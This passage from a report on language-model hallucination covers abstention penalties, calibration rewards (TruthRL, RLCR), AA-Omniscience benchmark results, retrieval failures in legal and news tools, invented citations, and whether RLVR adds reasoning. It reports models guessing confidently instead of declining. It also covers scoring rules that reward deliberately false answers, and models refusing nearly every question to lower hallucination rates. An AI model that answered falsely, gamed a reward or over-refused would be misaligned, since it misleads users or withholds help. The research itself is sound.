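Stating the rule without the check helped much less. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. All four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, which is worse than leaving every question blank. An instruction can thus reveal overconfidence without correcting it. Correcting it would probably require training, but the experiment did not retrain any model.

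### How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

Some kinds of training make the problem worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues questioned a Google model repeatedly to find out which facts it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on sets of question-and-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers about other facts it had known, and the damage grew roughly in line with the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage.

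A likely explanation is that the examples teach the model to guess as well as teaching it facts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 birthdays, and 300 of them belong to people who did not appear in its earlier training data. To imitate those 300 answers, the model has to produce precise dates without any information to base them on. It may then do the same for other people who are missing from its training data.

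That model predates 2025, and later results in *Knowing but Not Saying* suggest that some of the apparent harm from fine-tuning is only a change in answer style.

Developers can also edit the training examples, replacing answers the model does not know with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues tried this, the model answered fewer questions but got a larger share of those right. The examples have to fit the particular model, because reusing them on a larger model that knows the facts teaches it to withhold correct answers.

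Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it trains the model on answers the model produces itself. Yang and colleagues used it to improve recall without requiring a model to imitate facts it lacked. But they rewarded only correct answers, which gave the model no more reason to abstain than an ordinary benchmark does.

### Training with rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (2025) builds the penalty into training. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the rule with L = 1. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that question.

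Suppose that eight attempts at a hard question produce six wrong answers and two abstentions. If only correct answers earned a reward, all eight attempts would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. *TruthRL* scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the average is −0.75. The abstentions score above this average and the wrong answers below it, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. On an easier question, eight attempts might produce five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention. The average is then 0.375, so the abstention scores below it and training makes the model more likely to answer. An abstention scores above the average whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the threshold of one half.

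On four question-answering benchmarks, this training reduced hallucination by 28.9% compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The comparison is fairly clean because the methods differed mainly in their reward. However, the training uses a fixed threshold of one half, while a doctor and a quiz player would want different thresholds.

Another method trains the model to state its confidence and leaves the threshold to the user. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues called it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

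reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is a form of the Brier score, which Goel and colleagues also used for forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

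Not every penalty for poor calibration has both properties. A common alternative adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome (that its answer was right, or that it was wrong). Under that rule, an answer that is 50% likely to be right, stated with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better, scoring 0, by giving an answer it knew was false and stating 0% confidence.

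HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. On these questions, RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning but cut the calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, from 0.37 to 0.03. On new kinds of task, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it.

Good calibration alone does not reduce the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and gave each answer a confidence of 0%. Confidence scores become useful when readers pay attention to them or when a program hides answers that score below a chosen threshold.

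A successor, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On SimpleQA, which it had not trained for, the model was about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This suggests that a model can learn to judge its own answers in one subject and apply the skill in another, and it shows that calibration and knowledge can improve separately.

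### A year of progress on one test

These experiments used fairly small models. Developers of the largest models seldom publish their reward rules in detail, so outsiders have to judge the training by its results. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that makes this possible. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. The models cannot search the web. The instructions tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that no answer is better than a wrong one. They do not give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so the rubric is only partly open.

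A grading model sorts the answers into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The main score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

which is the average score at L = 1, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is

i/(p + i + a),

or the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

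In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate than Claude, at 39% against 36%, but their hallucination rates were 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

Scores then rose quickly. On a later edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but scored only 20. Claude Fable 5 later reached 43, and Artificial Analysis then gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 44. In October 2026 the company replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Models lost two points on average, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also by Artificial Analysis, lists scores on this harder version of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude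 Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The published figures allow a closer comparison of two of these models. Claude Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of the questions and scores 46, so it must be wrong on 68 − 46 = 22%. For Gemini 4 Carbon the known figures are the score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If A is its accuracy, its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − A), and therefore

A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54.

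This gives an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% of answers wrong. The last column of the table applies a penalty of 3, which is not part of the benchmark.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score (L = 1) | Score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (first version of the test) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 | −58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
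| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 improved on the leader of 2025 by answering more questions correctly. When it does not give the right answer, it is more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong one instead of declining, although the two models took different versions of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon answers somewhat fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but declines far more of the questions it would get wrong. About 7% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

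Not all newer models have followed Gemini's example. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. A model with a 59% hallucination rate has to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to match Gemini 4 Carbon's score.

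The spread between these systems is strong evidence that large language models can avoid frequent guessing. It is weaker evidence for any one technique, because the scores do not show whether Google used a reward like those in *TruthRL* or RLCR, a consistency check while the model thinks, or something else.

Incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis now includes this benchmark in its overall index of model ability, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. A developer can therefore gain a little in a prominent ranking by training a model to abstain, though most of the index still depends on completing tasks.

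### What models do without a warning

People rarely tell a chatbot that a wrong answer is worse than none. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer without that warning. They put 142 factual questions, each in two versions, to five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. One version was complete, and the other left out the person or thing the question was about, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked only for accurate and concise answers.

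The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the key detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the question was about, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. The model mentioned the missing context or said what it had assumed in only 27 of 471 such answers.

A model that guesses can still warn the reader with a hedge such as "I think" or "it might be". In this study, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one would sound less certain 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The published shares imply that ignoring every hedged answer would reduce the proportion of errors among the remaining answers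 only from about 44% to 40%.

This evidence limits what one can conclude from the Omniscience scores. A model that declines when told to be careful may still guess in an ordinary conversation, with little sign in its tone that it is guessing. But the study provides little evidence about the strongest systems, because Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used the lowest thinking settings, or none. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging. Some questions came from a benchmark designed to trick models, and 14 referred to multiple-choice options that the models could not see. Answers with mild qualifications such as "likely" also counted as unhedged, so fewer than 75.3% of errors were stated with complete assurance.

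Both of the study's human raters at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to correct 247 labels. If graders make the same mistake during training, they will penalize the behaviour that developers want to encourage.

### What excessive caution costs

A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question. On the first version of the Omniscience test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would have answered few of the questions correctly, had the lowest rate, 1%. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Its score is not among the top three, so it can be right on at most about 48% of the questions, and it fails to give a full answer to at least half. It would surely have answered some of those wrongly, but the hallucination rate does not show how many it would have answered correctly.

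This loss was small for GPT-5-mini, which gave about six more right answers per hundred questions when told to guess, but also 56 more wrong ones. The loss was larger with Gemini 3 Pro's consistency check, which gave up ten right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones. That is still a gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5, but not for someone who wants ideas to check for themselves and loses almost nothing when one is wrong.

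No single confidence threshold for answering suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify by how much. Users could state the penalty for a wrong answer, but few do, so developers have to choose a default or train the model to infer from the question how much harm a wrong answer would do.

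Abstaining is also less of a drawback when the model can ask what the user meant, give the part of the answer it is sure of, or search for the missing fact. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge but good judgement about its limits may suit systems with search tools, where they could look up the facts they lack. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%.

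## Whether retrieval keeps answers tied to sources

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned or that have changed since its training, and it gives readers a source to check. But this works only if the system finds the right passage and the model uses it correctly.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a part-time employee asks her company's AI assistant how many days of leave she gets, and the answer is in the staff handbook. A typical retrieval system takes five steps to answer her, and each can go wrong.

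| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Cuts the handbook into short passages | The heading "Part-time staff" lands in one passage and the number of days in another |
| Embed | Turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning | Passages on part-time and full-time leave get nearly the same numbers |
| Rank | Scores passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and keeps the top five | The right passage comes sixth |
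| Insert | Places the chosen passages in the model's input | Last year's handbook goes in too, with a different number |
| Generate | Has the model write an answer, often with a link | The model gives the full-time figure and links to the correct page |

A simple formula combines these failures:

share of wrong answers = f × m + (1 − f) × g.

Here f is how often the system finds the right passage, m is how often the model misuses a passage it has, and g is how often it guesses wrongly when the passage is missing. If f is 90%, m is 5% and g is 40%, misuse makes 4.5% of answers wrong and guessing another 4%, for a total of 8.5%. The table shows the effect of halving one kind of failure at a time, assuming that a model without the passage either guesses wrongly or declines to answer.

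| Change | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 85.5% | 6% |
| Halve the missed passages (f = 95%) | 6.75% | 90.25% | 3% |
| Halve the misuse (m = 2.5%) | 6.25% | 87.75% | 6% |
| Halve the wrong guesses (g = 20%) | 6.5% | 85.5% | 8% |

Reducing misuse lowers the share of wrong answers most, because misuse affects the 90% of questions where the search succeeds. Even a perfect search would leave 5% of answers wrong. Guessing matters more when the search is weaker. If the system finds the passage only 70% of the time, 15.5% of answers are wrong. Halving the wrong guesses then cuts that to 9.5%, while halving misuse cuts it only to 13.75%. Better search, however, adds the most right answers.

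### What embeddings cannot rank

The list of numbers for a passage is its embedding. One can picture an embedding of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1. They then score a document by multiplying each number in its embedding by the corresponding number in the question's embedding and adding up the results.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this method cannot return every combination of documents. Suppose that a collection has n documents, and that for every set of k documents there should be a question that ranks exactly that set on top. Suppose also that the lowest score inside the set has to beat the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then

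C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n.

The proof treats each question as a point at distance 1 from the centre of the space. If two questions have different target sets, some document belongs only to the first set and another only to the second. The first document must score at least 2γ higher than the second for the first question, and at least 2γ lower for the second question. That is possible only if the two questions lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All such balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d questions with different target sets.

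When γ = 0.1, a value Weller and colleagues call roughly standard, two-dimensional embeddings can retrieve at most 11² = 121 different sets of documents. Seventeen documents form 136 possible pairs, so these embeddings miss at least 15 of them. For a million documents, retrieving every possible set of 100 requires at least 425 dimensions, and retrieving every possible set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. Most embeddings for web search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

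The researchers then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Two documents answer each question. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. BM25, an older method that matches words and gives rare words more weight, was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", in a small version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

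The theorem explains less of this failure than it seems to. The small version has 46 documents, and the theorem requires only three dimensions for pairs among them. The researchers found a solution with 12 by adjusting the numbers directly. The embedding models had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, yet even the best found fewer than 60% of the right documents with its top two results. The main obstacle here must therefore be how these models turn text into numbers. The theorem also assumes that users might ask for any combination of documents, but real users may want only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

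### Reading everything or searching again

Giving the model every document avoids the problem of bad search rankings. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly. But those documents were very short. A library of 100,000 documents with 2,000 tokens each contains 200 million tokens, which is 200 times the capacity of a model that accepts one million. Long inputs are therefore a good substitute for retrieval when the question concerns one contract or case file, but not a whole law library, and the model can still misread the documents it is given.

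Another way is to let an agent search repeatedly. This helps when the agent needs the first result to know what to search for next. For example, to find out who produced the first album by Bobby Paterson's band, an agent can look up the band and then search for the album. Searching again for the same passage helps less, because the second search often fails for the same reason as the first, such as a paywall.

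Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well such agents check legal citations by putting errors modelled on real court filings into 1,300 short excerpts. GPT-5, working as an agent, detected 84.4% of the errors, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors detected with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together with the detection rate, this implies that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer using it would see more false alarms than real errors. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues point out that AI systems without access to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage, which a better model alone would not change.

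### When the documents do not contain the answer

Researchers can only tell a failed search from a misused passage if they know whether the retrieved documents contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the text added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

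The researchers applied this definition to about 1,450 questions from three collections, using a model that had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 trial cases. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still answered some questions wrong when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed these systems. When the context was insufficient, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time. In some cases the model had learned the answer in training, and in others the documents supplied a missing piece or the question allowed a lucky guess. The formula above leaves out these right answers.

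Adding documents also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer when the documents contain the answer. But the models also answered many questions wrongly when the documents were insufficient. Extending the text retrieved by the same search from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens barely changed how often the context was sufficient.

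Those models are now old, but newer ones still have this problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models 5,314 passages from US court opinions and asked which of several holdings (a court's ruling on a legal point) each passage was citing. For 1,670 passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding for between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (the much older GPT-4o-mini) of those passages. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and all used little or no thinking, so the largest models may do better. Demir halved Gemini's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second model agreed, one that returned a probability for each option instead of writing text. This left more cases for a person to review.

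### What legal research tools get wrong

Sellers have made their biggest promises about legal research tools. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI. In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this tool and two from Thomson Reuters for their paper *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They chose 202 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support.

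Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a much smaller collection of documents, gave incomplete answers or none to 62% of them, so its low hallucination rate partly reflects how little it answered.

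Many of the errors involved real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the words were similar. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court decided. A link to a real case is weak evidence that an answer is right, and it can make a false answer more convincing.

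Newer tests show better results, but they don't cover the same products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist tools and ChatGPT with web search on 200 questions about US law. The four products scored 78% to 81% on accuracy. Their overall scores, which also reflected the quality of the sources and the writing, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction to search, and average scores were 14 points lower on questions that covered more than one jurisdiction. The market leaders were missing, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Companies could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a customer of Vals AI.

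In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models and asked the resulting systems 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The best system used BM25 for search and GPT-5 as the language model. Only 1.5% of its claims about data protection and 1.2% of its claims about civil law lacked support in the evidence. But 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% of those on civil law contained at least one unsupported claim.

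The length of the answers explains most of this difference. An average answer on data protection made 17.9 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of the answers would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.985^17.9). For civil law, with 7.5 claims per answer, the same calculation gives about 9%. So a system can get nearly every detail right and still give many answers that a lawyer would have to correct.

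The search method also matters, but which one works better can depend on the model. When Das and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding model, the share of data protection answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20.1% to 36.2% with GPT-5 but fell from 30.9% to 20.1% with GPT-4. The exact rates may be unreliable, because a stricter count that includes only claims the evidence contradicts should always be lower than the count of all unsupported claims, yet for the best system on civil law it was 16.6%, twice as high.

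Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even an accurate summary is not enough, because a blog post or a dissenting opinion cannot justify the same conclusion as a binding statute. Checking whether a source can justify a legal conclusion takes legal knowledge as well as a database.

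### How AI assistants handle the news

Retrieval is harder for news in one respect, because the right answer can change within hours. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union coordinated and the BBC led.

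They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. In one answer, it presented a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

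Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An early death toll may have been accurate when an article reported it, but a model that copies it later will still be wrong.

The 45% figure includes missing context and poor attribution, so it doesn't measure how often assistants state falsehoods. The broadcasters graded the answers themselves, and they have an interest in how assistants treat their work. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' content where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The assistants were already improving at the time. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

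In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. A different test in August 2026 gave more encouraging results. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot recognised that the premise was false, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

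AI systems still draw on bad sources, as Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported, citing research by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). An answer that matches its source can still be false if the source is propaganda.

### Invented references in published papers

References to papers that do not exist have become more common, although they should be the easiest error for retrieval to prevent, because a program can look up the title. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimates that the four collections it studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate includes only the increase in untraceable titles above the rate before language models came into wide use, because typing errors and gaps in databases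 have always made some titles impossible to find.

By August 2025 the rate ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, an archive for biology, to 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Most affected papers contained only a few untraceable references. When journals published affected preprints, 85.3% of the untraceable references were still there.

Zhao and colleagues note that invented references kept increasing while retrieval and reasoning models improved. But they could not tell which tools researchers used, and the use of AI was growing too, so the increase does not show that retrieval fails to prevent invented references. If researchers took four times as many references from AI and the share of invented ones halved, the number of invented references would still double. The study does show that making a good remedy available is not enough, because people also have to use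 it.

Simple checks can filter out many incorrect references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 references from ten models and found that keeping only those that at least three models agreed on raised the share of correct ones from 16.5% to 95.6%. Looking up every title is more direct, but it may become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of untraceable papers have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Anyone relying on a careless search could mistake such an entry for proof that the paper exists.

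### Which errors retrieval removes, leaves and adds

Retrieval can remove errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge, as long as a reliable document contains the fact and the search finds that document. It suits these errors better than scaling does, because developers can add a document without retraining the model. It can also remove invented titles and case names if the system looks up each one before showing it.

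Retrieval does not remove a model's tendency to guess when the documents have no answer, or give it the judgement to tell a court's ruling from one side's argument. It also adds errors that a model working from memory would not make, such as repeating an outdated death toll or taking satire from a search result as fact.

Whether retrieval helps therefore depends on how often the model would be wrong without it. The system in the first example gets 8.5% of answers wrong. That is a large improvement for an obscure court case that the model would otherwise get wrong half the time, but it would make answers worse for a famous case that the model would get wrong only 2% of the time. A model could avoid some of this harm by searching only when its own answer is likely to be wrong, but it would need a way to estimate that.

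## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

A document can supply a missing fact, but it does little for a model that reasons badly with the facts it has. RLVR is the main technique for addressing that weakness, and it has clearly raised scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers have disagreed since April 2025 about why it works. It may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only help the model find solutions more often that it already found occasionally.

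### How RLVR changes a model

Most of the experiments in this dispute use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several attempts at one problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

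If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. Because the program checks only the final answer, a mistaken step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so their probability increases the most.

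As with *TruthRL*, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of including a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new ways of reasoning on such hard problems.

RLVR can therefore reinforce only what the model happens to write. It could still add reasoning ability, because the model changes during training and may later write things that the original model almost never would.

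### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

To compare a trained model with its base model (the version before RLVR), researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a right one.

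Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but less likely to use the approach the second one needs.

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is about eight times as accurate on a single try, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

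Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
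| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps greatly improved accuracy on both sets of problems, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps added 16 points in accuracy on the training problems but only three on the others, where pass@256 fell by more than four points.

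Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their RLVR-trained versions when allowed many attempts per problem (large k), in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A model that had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model scored higher than its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, while learning from a stronger model can expand what they are able to solve.

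How much this matters depends on whether the user can check answers. A user with a proof checker needs only one correct attempt in 256, so the model becomes less useful to them if it can no longer solve some problems in any attempt. But a user who reads a single answer gains a lot when accuracy rises from 10% to 28%, even if the model has learned no new kind of reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

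One reply is that pass@k counts base models' lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

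They also offer a proof that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, unsound: −p(α − β)/σ.

Training favors sound reasoning, on average, whenever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, and that 90% of those attempts and 10% of the others reach the right answer. The average advantage, which measures an attempt's reward relative to other attempts at the same question, is then 1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for unsound ones. But training still rewards some bad reasoning, because 18% of all attempts are sound and right while 8%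 are unsound and right, so nearly a third of the rewarded attempts are unsound. Wen and colleagues found that many right answers to easy training questions still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 training steps, although the share with sound reasoning was rising.

Luck does not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Base models also caught up on programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues had to rely on a small language model to judge the reasoning, although they ran each check several times and inspected some judgements by hand. On two easier test sets, their measure showed little difference between the models.

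### Whether earlier experiments stopped too soon

The 2025 paper *ProRL* objected that earlier experiments trained models on too few kinds of task and for too short a time. It reported that longer training let a model solve some problems that its base model missed even with many tries. Wen and colleagues note that the paper also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, and about 16,000 hours of GPU time. Models in long runs tend to settle on a narrow set of answers, which leaves little variety to learn from. To counter this, the researchers penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which they replaced with a newer one whenever progress stalled. Accuracy on a single attempt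 (pass@1) rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These results show that long training can keep improving accuracy, but not whether the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it. The starting model had also learned from a stronger one, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Short training may teach a model little reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short run mainly taught a model to present its answers in the required format. Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient measure, which suggests a real but modest gain in reasoning. In a separate test on school mathematics, the model trained with RLVR solved 29 problems that the base model's most probable answer got wrong, but the base model solved all 29 within 64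 tries.

### What controlled experiments found in 2026

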